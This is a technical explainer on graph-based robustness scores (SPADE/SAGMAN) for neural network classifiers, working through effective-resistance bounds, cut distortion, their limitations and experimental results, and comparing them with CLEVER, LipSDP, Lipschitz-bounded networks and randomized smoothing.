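A network is sensitive if it sends inputs that are close together to outputs that are far apart. The distance mapping distortion (DMD) of two samples p and q expresses this as a ratio, their distance on the output graph divided by their distance on the input graph:

γ(p, q) = d_Y(p, q) / d_X(p, q).

Cheng and colleagues use effective resistance for both distances. Let L_X and L_Y be the Laplacians of the input and output graphs, and let e be the vector with 1 at p, −1 at q and 0 everywhere else. Then

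γ(p, q) = e′L_Y⁺e / e′L_X⁺e.

In the four-sample example, samples 1 and 4 have resistance 3/4 on the input cycle and 3 on the output path, so their DMD is 4. The DMD is 2 for the two pairs of opposite corners and 4/3 for the other three pairs.

The worst case for a model is γ_max, the largest DMD over all pairs of samples. Finding it directly requires computing two resistances for every pair. Cheng and colleagues instead compute the model score, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix L_Y⁺L_X, and prove that this score is an upper bound on γ_max.

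### Proof of the bound

Assume that both graphs are connected. The entries of e sum to zero for every pair of samples. Taking the maximum over all nonzero vectors v whose entries sum to zero, instead of only those that represent pairs, can only raise it:

γ_max ≤ max over v of [ v′L_Y⁺v / v′L_X⁺v ].

The denominator is always positive, because L_X⁺ sends only constant vectors to zero. Call the maximum λ. At the maximum the derivative of the quotient with respect to v is zero, which gives

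L_Y⁺v = λL_X⁺v.

Multiply both sides by L_X. The product L_X L_X⁺ does not change a vector whose entries sum to zero, so

L_X L_Y⁺v = λv.

Now let u = L_Y⁺v, so that v = L_Y u. Substituting gives

L_X u = λL_Y u.

So λ is a generalized eigenvalue of the two Laplacians. Multiplying by L_Y⁺ gives L_Y⁺L_X u = λu, which makes λ an ordinary eigenvalue of L_Y⁺L_X as well. Running the steps backwards turns every nonzero eigenvalue of that matrix into a value of the quotient, so the maximum is the largest eigenvalue:

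γ_max ≤ λ_max(L_Y⁺L_X).

Multiplying L_X u = λL_Y u by u′ gives a second formula for the score:

λ_max = max over nonconstant u of [ u′L_X u / u′L_Y u ].

The input graph is now in the numerator because this formula uses the Laplacians, whereas the resistances use their pseudoinverses. The vector u gives each sample a number, and the quotient is large when these numbers differ a lot across input edges but little across output edges. This happens when the network has separated samples that were neighbours in the input graph.

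In the four-sample example, the input graph is the output graph plus one edge, between samples 1 and 4. The quotient is therefore

1 + (u₁ − u₄)² / [(u₁ − u₂)² + (u₂ − u₃)² + (u₃ − u₄)²].

The fraction is largest when the three steps in the denominator are equal. For example, u = (3, 1, −1, −3) gives 36/12 = 3. The score is 4, which equals the DMD of samples 1 and 4, so the bound is tight here. The other two nonzero eigenvalues are both 1.

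Anyone implementing the method should check the order of the matrices, because Cheng and colleagues print the equation in SAGMAN with L_X and L_Y swapped. The eigenvalues of the printed equation are the reciprocals of the intended ones, which in this example are 1/4, 1 and 1.

A computer can find the score by power iteration. Starting from a random vector, it repeatedly multiplies by L_X and then solves a linear system in L_Y. In *A Generalized Cheeger Inequality*, Koutis, Miller and Peng (2014) describe this procedure for pairs of Laplacians and note that the number of rounds grows as log N divided by the relative error. The result approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, since no vector gives a quotient above it. A score computed to within 1% can therefore be up to 1% too low, so it may not be a valid bound.

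### How far the score can exceed the largest DMD

Swapping the two graphs gives a case where the bound is not tight. Suppose a network maps four inputs in a row to the corners of a square. Every DMD becomes the reciprocal of its earlier value, so the largest is 3/4. The eigenvalues become 1, 1 and 1/4, so the score is 1. The quotient reaches 1 at v = (−1, 2, −1, 0), which does not correspond to any single pair of samples. This vector describes two units of current entering at sample 2 and one unit leaving at each of samples 1 and 3.

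The same exchange gives a lower limit on the DMD. In *SALMAN*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove that the smallest DMD is at least 1/λ_max(L_X⁺L_Y). For the original example, this limit is 1 and the smallest DMD is 4/3. *SALMAN* also treats a very small DMD as a weakness, because the model then gives nearly the same output for distant inputs.

A short calculation limits the gap between the score and γ_max. L_X is the sum of w_pq·ee′ over the input edges, so the eigenvalues of L_Y⁺L_X add up to

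Σ over input edges of w_pq · R_Y(p, q),

where R_Y is the resistance on the output graph. In the example, the four input edges have output resistances 1, 1, 1 and 3, and their sum of 6 matches the eigenvalues 4 + 1 + 1. If R_X, the resistance on the input graph, replaces R_Y, the sum is N − 1. Since R_Y is at most γ_max times R_X on every edge, the score lies between two multiples of the largest DMD:

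γ_max ≤ λ_max ≤ (N − 1) · γ_max.

The score can be at most three times the largest DMD with four samples, and at most 59,999 times with 60,000 samples, so a high score alone does not show that the network has stretched any single pair by a large factor. The average of the nonzero eigenvalues is easier to interpret because it equals a weighted average of the DMD over the input edges, with weights proportional to w_pq · R_X(p, q). In the example, both averages are 2.

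### Cuts and clusters

The score also limits how the network can separate whole groups of samples. The cut of a set S is the total weight of the edges between S and the rest of the graph. Cheng and colleagues define the cut mapping distortion of S as

ζ(S) = cut_Y(S) / cut_X(S).

A small ζ(S) means that many edges connect the group to other samples on the input graph, but few do on the output graph. Their second theorem states that, for every set S,

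ζ(S) ≥ 1/λ_max.

To prove this, let u be 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Only edges that cross the boundary of S add their weight to u′Lu, so u′Lu equals the cut. The quotient u′L_X u / u′L_Y u is therefore cut_X(S)/cut_Y(S), which cannot exceed λ_max.

In the example, one edge leaves the set S = {1, 2} on the path and two leave it on the cycle, so ζ(S) = 1/2. No other set has a smaller ratio, so the theorem's lower bound of 1/4 is half the true minimum.

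Cuts make the score useful independently of pairwise resistances. Von Luxburg and colleagues showed that resistances on large, well-connected neighbourhood graphs depend almost entirely on the degrees of the two nodes. (*Effective Resistances and Commute Times in Sparse Random Geometric Graphs* (2026) describes their relation to ordinary distance on sparser random graphs as an open question.) The score can be high even when these resistances hardly change. Suppose a class of 1,000 images has 2,000 edges to other classes on the input graph but only 10 on the output graph, and both graphs are otherwise well connected, with degrees near 10. The input resistance between an image inside the class and one outside it is about 0.2. On the output graph, the ten connecting edges add roughly 0.1, so the DMD is about 1.5. But ζ is 10/2,000, so the score is at least 200.

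Koutis and colleagues prove a partial converse. The conductance φ of a graph is the smallest value, over all sets, of the cut divided by the total degree of the set or of its complement, whichever is smaller. Applied to the output and input graphs, their inequality becomes

1/ζ_min ≤ λ_max ≤ 8 / (ζ_min · φ_Y),

where ζ_min is the smallest cut mapping distortion and φ_Y is the conductance of the output graph. In the four-sample example φ_Y is 1/3, so the limits are 2 and 48 around a score of 4. For the class of 1,000 images, φ_Y is at most about 10/10,000, or 0.001. If that class gives the minimum for both ζ and φ, the score lies somewhere between 200 and 1.6 million. The upper limit is weakest when the output graph has a severe bottleneck, as it does when a classifier separates the classes well.

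The proof also shows that we can find a badly separated group if we sort the samples by their values in the leading eigenvector and check the cut at each position. In the example, the eigenvector (3, 1, −1, −3) gives the sets {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}, which all have the minimum ratio of 1/2.

However, two images with different labels may be neighbours in pixel space, and an accurate network has to give them different outputs. Removing the edge between two such images lowers ζ and can raise the score even if the network is robust around both. A difference in score is therefore easier to interpret as a difference in sensitivity when the networks have similar accuracy.

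### Inputs outside the sample

Cheng and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound on the "best Lipschitz constant under the manifold setting". In SAGMAN they write the claim as

γ_max ≤ K* ≤ λ_max,

where K* is the smallest K such that d_Y(p, q) ≤ K · d_X(p, q) for all pairs. Graph distances exist only between samples in the graph. Over those pairs, K* equals γ_max by definition, so the theorem limits the DMD of the sampled pairs and no others. A constant for the whole data manifold could be larger than the score, because the score does not depend on the network's outputs at other inputs. A network could return 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the four corners of the square and jump by a million just beside one corner, and its score would still be 4.

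Ordinary classifiers can behave in this way. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes two training points from different classes and a classifier that switches its output at the plane halfway between them. The function is flat around both points but has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that one pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function barely changes elsewhere. This increase can't be detected from a sample that doesn't include the pair.

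The difficulty applies to any method that samples a function. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the constant without sampling every input, since the constant is a maximum over all of them. Samples can support a lower confidence bound, which approaches the true constant as the data grow. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected similarly to CLEVER's estimates from sampled gradients: "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that when the gradients are uninformative, CLEVER overestimates the perturbation needed to fool a network. The model score avoids this failure because it does not use gradients, but it also depends on a finite sample.

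The best defence is that a large enough sample will probably include a pair close to the worst case. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) proves a result of this kind for ordinary Lipschitz constants. With n uniform random samples from a d-dimensional region, and under a mild assumption about the function, the probability that no pair gives an estimate within a tolerance δ of the true constant is at most

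3 · exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where κ depends on d. In two dimensions with δ = 0.1, the exponent is −n/1,000 if κ is 1, so several thousand samples are enough. In 20 dimensions it is −n/10³⁹, and no dataset is large enough for the guarantee to have any force. This is a worst-case result, and real networks may be easier to sample. A score can also rank models correctly without being a bound for unseen inputs, but experiments have to establish that it does.

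### Squared distances

A Lipschitz constant is a ratio of distances, while the DMD is a ratio of resistances, which are squared distances. The square root of the score, which is 2 in the example, is therefore comparable to a Lipschitz constant.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the score as it is. *Effective resistance is more than distance* (2020) proves that both the resistance and its square root are metrics, so a Lipschitz constant defined with resistances is mathematically valid. Taking the square root also preserves order, so it cannot change which of two models has the higher score. The choice between the two matters only if someone uses the score as a constant, for example by dividing a classification margin by it to get a safe radius.

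Neither version is reliable for that purpose. If the square in the example has sides of length 1, the actual distances are easy to compare:

| Pair | DMD | Square root of DMD | Output distance / input distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4/3 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The network stretches the distance between samples 1 and 4 by a factor of 3. The square root of the score is less than 3, so it is not an upper bound even for the four samples, mainly because resistances add along a path. The three output steps have a total resistance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, while the squared distance from 0 to 3 is 9. The unadjusted score of 4 exceeds 3 only by coincidence, as changing the units of the output shows.

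### Outputs of different sizes

An unweighted kNN graph doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs, so neither does the score. If the outputs in the example were 100 times larger, the network would stretch the distance between samples 1 and 4 by a factor of 300, but its score would still be 4.

For a classifier, ignoring the overall size of the outputs can be an advantage. Multiplying every class score by 100 changes no prediction. It multiplies the classification margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so their ratio, the safe radius, does not change. Scale also matters when comparing layers within one network. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) warns that raw Euclidean distances are not comparable across layers, because the weights expand or shrink them arbitrarily. It therefore divides all the distances in a layer by the largest one.

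That normalization removes the overall scale but preserves relative distances, whereas an unweighted kNN graph discards both. If the network maps the four corners to 0, 1, 100 and 101, the mutual kNN graph with k = 2 is still the path 1-2-3-4. Sample 2 has samples 1 and 3 as its nearest neighbours, and sample 3 has samples 4 and 2, so the edge across the gap remains. The score is 4 again, although samples 2 and 3 are now 99 units apart and the samples in each outer pair are only 1 unit apart. A change of units could not produce this difference, because it would scale all the distances equally.

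Weighted edges restore the missing information about scale. Before any pruning, SAGMAN's weights of 1 over the squared distance give the original example a score of 4, because all the relevant distances are 1. When the outputs are 100 times larger, the output weights fall to 1/10,000 and the score rises to 40,000. The square root of the score rises from 2 to 200, in proportion to the outputs, as a Lipschitz constant would, but remains below the true ratio of 300. The analyst then has to decide which differences in scale are meaningful. SAGMAN builds its output graph from probabilities after the softmax, so output distances cannot exceed √2, whereas distances between SPADE's class scores are unbounded.

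### Disconnected output graphs

The proof requires that any vector u for which u′L_Y u is zero also makes u′L_X u zero, which is true whenever the output graph is connected. The condition fails if the output graph splits into two pieces that the input graph connects. If u is 1 on one piece and −1 on the other, u′L_Y u is zero but u′L_X u is positive, so the quotient is infinite. The DMD of any pair of nodes in different pieces is also infinite.

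The formula L_Y⁺L_X can hide this problem. The pseudoinverse leaves every zero eigenvalue at zero, including the extra one, so the largest eigenvalue of L_Y⁺L_X is still finite. If the path in the example loses its middle edge, leaving only edges 1-2 and 3-4, this eigenvalue falls from 4 to 2. A program that does not check that the graph is connected would therefore report a better score for a network that has separated the samples more severely.

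Adding a small number τ to the diagonal of L_Y makes the quotient finite, but the score then depends on τ. For the broken path, the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) gives a quotient of 8/(4τ), so the score is at least 200 when τ is 0.01 and at least 2,000 when τ is 0.001. Increasing k until the output graph is connected avoids this arbitrary constant, but it also changes both graphs, so scores are comparable only if every model uses the same k.

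An infinite score is arguably correct, since the network has separated samples that were connected. But it cannot rank two networks whose output graphs are both disconnected. Accurate classification can also produce an infinite score, because a network that groups each class tightly leaves few samples with neighbours in another class.

### Natural neighbours and attack radii

Even perfectly measured distances between samples would cover a different scale from an adversarial attack. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart training images with different labels are, using the p = ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1. The measurement excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images in two datasets, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from nine broad classes). The paper also repeated the measurement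 after giving every image a random label.

| Dataset | Attack radius | Closest pair with different labels | Average distance to nearest image with a different label | Same average with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

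The random labels make it possible to estimate the length of a typical edge. With nine or ten classes, about nine in ten of the other images get a different random label, so the last column is close to the average distance to the nearest image of any class. This distance is about 15 times the attack radius for CIFAR-10, nine times for MNIST and nearly 100 times for Restricted ImageNet. Edges in a kNN graph also connect images to more distant neighbours, such as the second, tenth or hundredth.

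These ratios depend on the norm. An attack can change every pixel by the full radius, while two natural images may differ by their maximum amount in only a few pixels, so the gap between the attack size and the distance between images can be smaller in the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, an attack with radius 0.031 can move an image a Euclidean distance of up to 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7.

The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its distance. Natural images differ mostly along the data manifold, but an attacker can move an image off it. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that the number of directions off the manifold grows with the gap between its dimension and that of the input space. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks, this gap makes a normally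 trained network more vulnerable in these directions without affecting its performance on natural data.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found that the region a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the natural images of that class. They sampled the region by repeatedly starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network gave the class more than 90% probability. A variance-based measure gave the region about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images. A measure based on nearest-neighbour distances gave at least 500 for the region and about 20 for the natural images. A region that fills nearly all the available dimensions passes close to almost every image, including images of other classes. The network classified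 94.8% of natural test images correctly, but none under attack.

A kNN graph of natural images contains almost no information about those other directions. Two networks with the same outputs on every sample have the same output graph and the same score, even if only one is robust. Yang and colleagues show how far robustness can vary among accurate networks. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network classified every training image correctly but had 0% test accuracy under attack. To show that a robust network was possible, they trained another with access to the test images, and it reached 100% accuracy, and 99.99% under attack. The correct labels alone could not distinguish these two networks, but their scores may differ because the graph uses all ten class scores and not just the predicted label.

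The score can still be informative if stretching between neighbouring natural images tends to accompany stretching around each image. Training for robustness also changes a network's class scores on natural images. Yang and colleagues also tested the training method TRADES, which penalizes differences between a network's outputs on an image and on a perturbed copy. On CIFAR-10 test images, the strongest version lowered the estimated local Lipschitz constant from 426 to 13 and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 46%, but it lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 94% to 84%.

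An analyst could address the difference in scale more directly by adding perturbed copies of the images to both graphs. The edges would have to be weighted by distance, because in an unweighted graph an edge to a nearly identical copy counts the same as an edge to a different image. The score would depend on which attack produced the copies, and making them with PGD would require access to the network's weights.

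## How well the model-level score tracks measured robustness

The model score is an upper bound on the DMD of the sampled pairs, but the proof does not cover perturbed images, so only experiments can show whether a network with a lower score is also harder to attack. Cheng and colleagues tested this by scoring networks they expected to differ in robustness.

### Computing the score

Power iteration spends most of its time solving linear systems in L_Y. Cheng and colleagues suggest algebraic multigrid solvers, which first solve a coarser version of the graph and use the result to speed up the full problem. They compared power iteration with eigs, MATLAB's built-in eigenvalue routine, on networks without adversarial training:

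| Dataset | k | Score from eigs | Score from power iteration | Error | Time, eigs | Time, power iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 98.64 | 98.38 | 0.26% | 9.22 s | 5.88 s |
| MNIST | 20 | 81.14 | 80.83 | 0.38% | 16.19 s | 7.62 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 398.16 | 396.48 | 0.42% | 11.96 s | 2.65 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 311.49 | 310.21 | 0.41% | 19.40 s | 7.29 s |

All four results from power iteration are slightly too low, as the theory predicts. An error below 0.5% is harmless for ranking networks whose scores differ by several percent. The times cover only computing the eigenvalue, not running the network on every image or searching for neighbours.

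### Scores of adversarially trained networks

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues scored networks adversarially trained at different perturbation radii, where radius 0 means ordinary training. They used the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, and later added CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, with 90,000 test images.

| Test set | Training radii | Scores, k = 10 | Scores, k = 20 |
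|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 42, 40, 37, 33 | 41, 39, 36, 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 432, 256, 200, 171, 79 | 344, 195, 160, 128, 61 |
| CINIC-10 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 649, 348, 286, 274 | 1,394, 268, 220, 210 |

The score falls as the training radius rises in every row, and also on CINIC-10 with k = 50 and k = 100. Random scores would have only a 1 in 120 chance of putting five networks in the right order, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The fall is about 80% on CIFAR-10 but only about 20% on MNIST, even though adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack on MNIST. The score may therefore rank networks by robustness without measuring how much more robust one is than another.

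Cheng and colleagues also combined several eigenvalues into one number, the Riemannian distance between the two Laplacians, √(Σ log² λᵢ). In the four-sample example the eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 1, so the distance is log 4, or 1.39. On CIFAR-10 they used only the ten largest eigenvalues, and the distance again fell as the training radius rose.

A weakness of this evidence is that it ranks the networks by training radius, and Cheng and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for the networks in the table. A larger training radius does not always make a network more robust. In another of their experiments, raising the radius of ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 8 to 14 lowered accuracy on clean images from 82% to 75%, and accuracy against attacks of radius 2 from 75% to 70%.

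Clean accuracy could also explain the trend, since a network that separates the classes less sharply tends to score lower whether or not it resists attacks. Any quantity that changes steadily with the training radius would pass the same test. A stronger test would compare networks with similar clean accuracy but different accuracy under attack.

Measurements on individual edges also suggest that the model score may fall more because of extra connections between groups of samples than because the worst pairs are stretched less. Cheng and colleagues took 100 random edges of the input graph and measured the shortest path between their endpoints on the output graph. With k = 10, the average on CIFAR-10 fell from 6.8 for the ordinary network to 5.3 for the network trained at radius 2. For the 100 edges that the leading eigenvector marked as most stretched, the averages were 11.4, 11.5, 9.7, 12.5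 and 8.0 in order of training radius. On MNIST, the average for the most stretched edges rose from 6.6 to 7.7 while the model score fell from 42 to 33.

The 13 networks across the three datasets all had the same kind of training. *GREAT Score* (2023), which proposes another score for whole models, used a broader test, comparing rankings of 17 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks with measured accuracy under attack. The same comparison would be straightforward to run for SPADE, which needs only outputs.

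### Results that do not fit

The MNIST scores differ widely between the two tables above. An ordinary network with k = 10 scores 98.64 in the solver comparison but 42 in the main experiment. With k = 20, the scores are 81.14 and 41. The CIFAR-10 scores differ by less than 10%. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the MNIST discrepancy. If it arose because they trained two separate networks, chance variation between ordinary networks is far larger than the effect of adversarial training, which changed the score by only nine points. They report only single scores, and repeating each training run with several random seeds would show how much the scores vary.

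The CINIC-10 score of 1,394 also looks wrong. Going from k = 10 to k = 20 lowers the score of each adversarially trained network by about 23% but more than doubles the ordinary network's score. A 23% reduction would have given the ordinary network a score of about 500. It still has the highest score, so the ranking is unchanged. But a maximum can depend on one weak connection in the output graph, so an unexplained jump of this size makes any single score less trustworthy.

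The number of neighbours, k, can also change the ranking. Cheng and colleagues varied k from 5 to 20 for five versions of LeNet-5, a small network, on MNIST and five of ResNet-50, a deeper one, on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ranking was correct for every k they tested. On MNIST, the network trained at radius 0.4 was out of place when k was below 10, but the order was correct at k = 20. They recommend a relatively large k, such as 20. However, they could recognize the right k because they already knew the intended order, which a user with an unfamiliar model would not know.

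The two CIFAR-10 networks trained at radii 4 and 8 are a more serious problem. They were left out because their output graphs are disconnected, which makes their scores infinite. Taken literally, those scores would mean that the networks with the strongest adversarial training are the least robust. The downward trend on CIFAR-10 is known only up to radius 2.

The score also changed direction in a test of natural robustness, which is resistance to noise and similar damage not designed to fool the model. Cheng and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained using AugMix, a way of processing training images that improves this kind of robustness.

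| Network | Clean images, ordinary | Clean images, AugMix | Corrupted images, ordinary | Corrupted images, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 213 | 150 | 40 | 61 |
| DenseNet | 152 | 129 | 34 | 53 |
| ResNeXt | 615 | 571 | 52 | 294 |
| WRN | 784 | 738 | 73 | 100 |

AugMix lowers every network's score on clean images but raises it on corrupted ones, nearly sixfold for ResNeXt. A likely reason is that corruption makes a network trained without AugMix confuse the classes, which adds edges between classes to the output graph and lowers the score. A network trained with AugMix keeps the classes apart, so its score is higher. If so, a low score can be a sign of failure, and anyone using the score should also check accuracy on the same images.

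The score varies more between architectures than it does with AugMix. On clean images, the ordinary AllConv network scores 213 and the AugMix version of WRN scores 738. Depth may contribute, since Cheng and colleagues found higher scores at later layers of a network on two synthetic datasets. The evidence for using the score to compare versions of one architecture does not apply to comparisons between architectures.

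### Other ways to measure sensitivity

Other methods measure sensitivity around an input or over all possible inputs. They differ in how much access to the model they need.

| Method | Access needed | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE model score | Outputs on a dataset | Upper bound on the DMD of sampled pairs | One run per image, two neighbour searches and one eigenvalue |
| CLEVER | Gradients | None; it estimates a safe radius | 512,000 gradients per image and rival class, by default |
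| Product of layer norms | Weights | Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, often very loose | One spectral norm per layer |
| Semidefinite programming | Weights | Tighter upper bound | An optimization problem that grows with the network |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Control over design and training | Safe radius around each input | Special training, then one run per input |
| Randomized smoothing | Outputs on noisy copies of an input | Safe radius for a modified classifier, with a stated confidence | Many runs per input |

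### CLEVER

CLEVER estimates the safe radius m/K, the margin over a rival class divided by the local Lipschitz constant. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimate K in four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance R of the image, and use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores at each one.
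2. Keep the largest gradient norm in the batch.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its upper endpoint as K.

The last step relies on extreme value theory. If the suitably rescaled maximum of many independent draws converges to a distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, which suits a gradient norm that cannot exceed K. By fitting this family, CLEVER can estimate a maximum larger than any gradient norm it sampled. The final score is the smaller of m/K and R.

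A successful attack can check an estimated safe radius, because the true radius cannot exceed the size of a perturbation that fools the network. Weng and colleagues ran a strong Euclidean attack on 100 ImageNet images. When the attack targeted the least likely class, the CLEVER score was too large for 4% of images on MobileNet and ResNet-50, and for 25% on Inception-v3. A user cannot tell which scores are too large without running the attack.

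Goodfellow constructed a case where CLEVER fails almost completely. A staircase function placed in front of a network rounds every pixel value to one of 255 levels. The network behaves much as before, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER scores it as nearly constant and therefore extremely robust. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp makes the function Lipschitz continuous, as the theory requires, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps. The score does not distinguish a robust network from one with uninformative gradients.

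Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is for designers who know how their network processes its input. These designers can skip the rounding step during backpropagation and take the gradient of the network behind it. The paper tests this on an ImageNet network, with the most likely rival class as the target. The average score was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with pixel values cut from 8 bits to 3, so rounding no longer inflated the score. This method handles the staircase that rounding creates, but the user has to know that the gradients are misleading.

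Cheng and colleagues saw CLEVER fail without deliberately introducing a staircase. On 100 random MNIST images, the average CLEVER radius was 68.5 for an ordinary network and 0.43 for one trained at radius 0.3. If pixel values span a range of 1, no two MNIST images can be more than 28 apart in Euclidean distance, so 68.5 cannot be a safe radius. The two averages are also in the opposite order from what was expected.

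### Bounds from the weights

The product of the layers' spectral norms is the simplest bound computed from the weights. Luo and colleagues describe how SeqLip, a 2018 method, tightens it by checking whether neighbouring layers stretch the same direction most. If these directions were independent and random in very wide layers, the product would be too large by a factor of about π for each pair of neighbouring layers, or π⁹ (about 30,000) for ten layers. Trained layers are not independent, so the true factor can be quite different.

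Semidefinite programming uses more information about the activations. For a network with one hidden layer, compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let zᵢ be the resulting change in the input of neuron i and aᵢ the change in its output. A ReLU never decreases and never has a slope above 1, so aᵢ lies between 0 and zᵢ, and

aᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ) ≥ 0.

With W₀ and W₁ for the two weight matrices and z = W₀Δx, the LipSDP method looks for nonnegative numbers tᵢ and the smallest L such that, for every Δx and a,

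‖W₁a‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + 2 Σ tᵢaᵢ(zᵢ − aᵢ) ≤ 0.

The sum cannot be negative for a real pair of inputs, so the change in output, ‖W₁a‖, is at most L‖Δx‖. The condition holds exactly when a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue, a constraint that a semidefinite programming solver can handle.

For example, the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Each layer has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. With t₁ = t₂ = 1 and L = 1, the left side of the condition becomes −(Δx − a₁ − a₂)², which is never positive, so LipSDP gives a bound of 1. The bound stays above 0 because LipSDP constrains each neuron separately, so it allows one to be active while the other is not, which never happens in this network.

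*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a separate multiplier for each neuron, as above, because a version of LipSDP that also links different neurons has known counterexamples.

The main obstacle is size, since LipSDP's matrix condition grows with the depth of the network, as *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes. A newer method, ECLipsE, processes the layers one at a time, so its memory use does not grow with depth. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adapts this approach to a region around one input. Its strict upper bounds approach the size of the network's exact derivative as the region shrinks, so they suit the safe-radius formula better than a global constant does. Exact algorithms also exist, but *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes their running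 time as exponential.

### Certified radii

The most successful certificates come from networks designed to have a small, known Lipschitz constant. If the whole vector of class scores has Euclidean Lipschitz constant L, the difference between two scores has a constant of at most √2·L, so the certified radius is the margin divided by √2·L. A large margin is not enough, as an example from Brau and colleagues illustrates. On one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

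Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reached 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, and 81.7% with a larger network and extra training images from a generative model. On ImageNet, its two-billion-parameter networks reached 41.2% at that radius and 22.4% at radius 1. These are strong results for exact guarantees, but the radii are small. An attack that changes each pixel value by 0.031 can move a CIFAR-10 image 12 times as far as the 36/255 radius.

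Certificates depend on correct software as well as correct theorems. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in the reference code of one certifier, GloRo. In one demonstration, GloRo certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance. They also warn that stopping power iteration early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. The same kind of error in SPADE's solver matters less, because nobody converts the model score into a safe radius.

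Randomized smoothing shows that a safe radius does not require access to the weights. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and predicts the class with the most votes. If the two leading classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under this noise, the prediction is safe within a Euclidean radius of

(σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The probabilities come from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, and more confidence takes more runs. It also applies to the voting classifier rather than to the original model, which may still change its answer after a much smaller perturbation.

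## Robustness scores for individual samples

The model score is a single number for the whole network, but the eigenvectors show which inputs the network handles badly. In the four-sample example, the leading generalized eigenvector is proportional to (3, 1, −1, −3). Its largest difference across an input edge is between samples 1 and 4, which the network maps far apart even though they are neighbors in the input graph. Cheng and colleagues use these differences to score each edge of the input graph, then average the scores of a sample's edges to score the sample. A sample with a high score should be easy to attack.

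### From eigenvectors to scores

Number the generalized eigenvalues from the largest, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, with eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … that satisfy L_X vᵢ = λᵢL_Y vᵢ. Keep the first r of them and give each sample p the coordinates

√λ₁ · v₁(p), …, √λᵣ · vᵣ(p).

The edge score of two neighbours p and q on the input graph is the squared distance between their points:

s(p, q) = Σ λᵢ(vᵢ(p) − vᵢ(q))², summed from i = 1 to r.

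A large eigenvalue belongs to a vector that changes a lot across input edges but little across output edges, so multiplying by λᵢ gives the most weight to the worst distortions. The sample score is the average over the set N(p) of p's neighbours on the input graph:

s(p) = (1/|N(p)|) · Σ s(p, q), summed over q in N(p).

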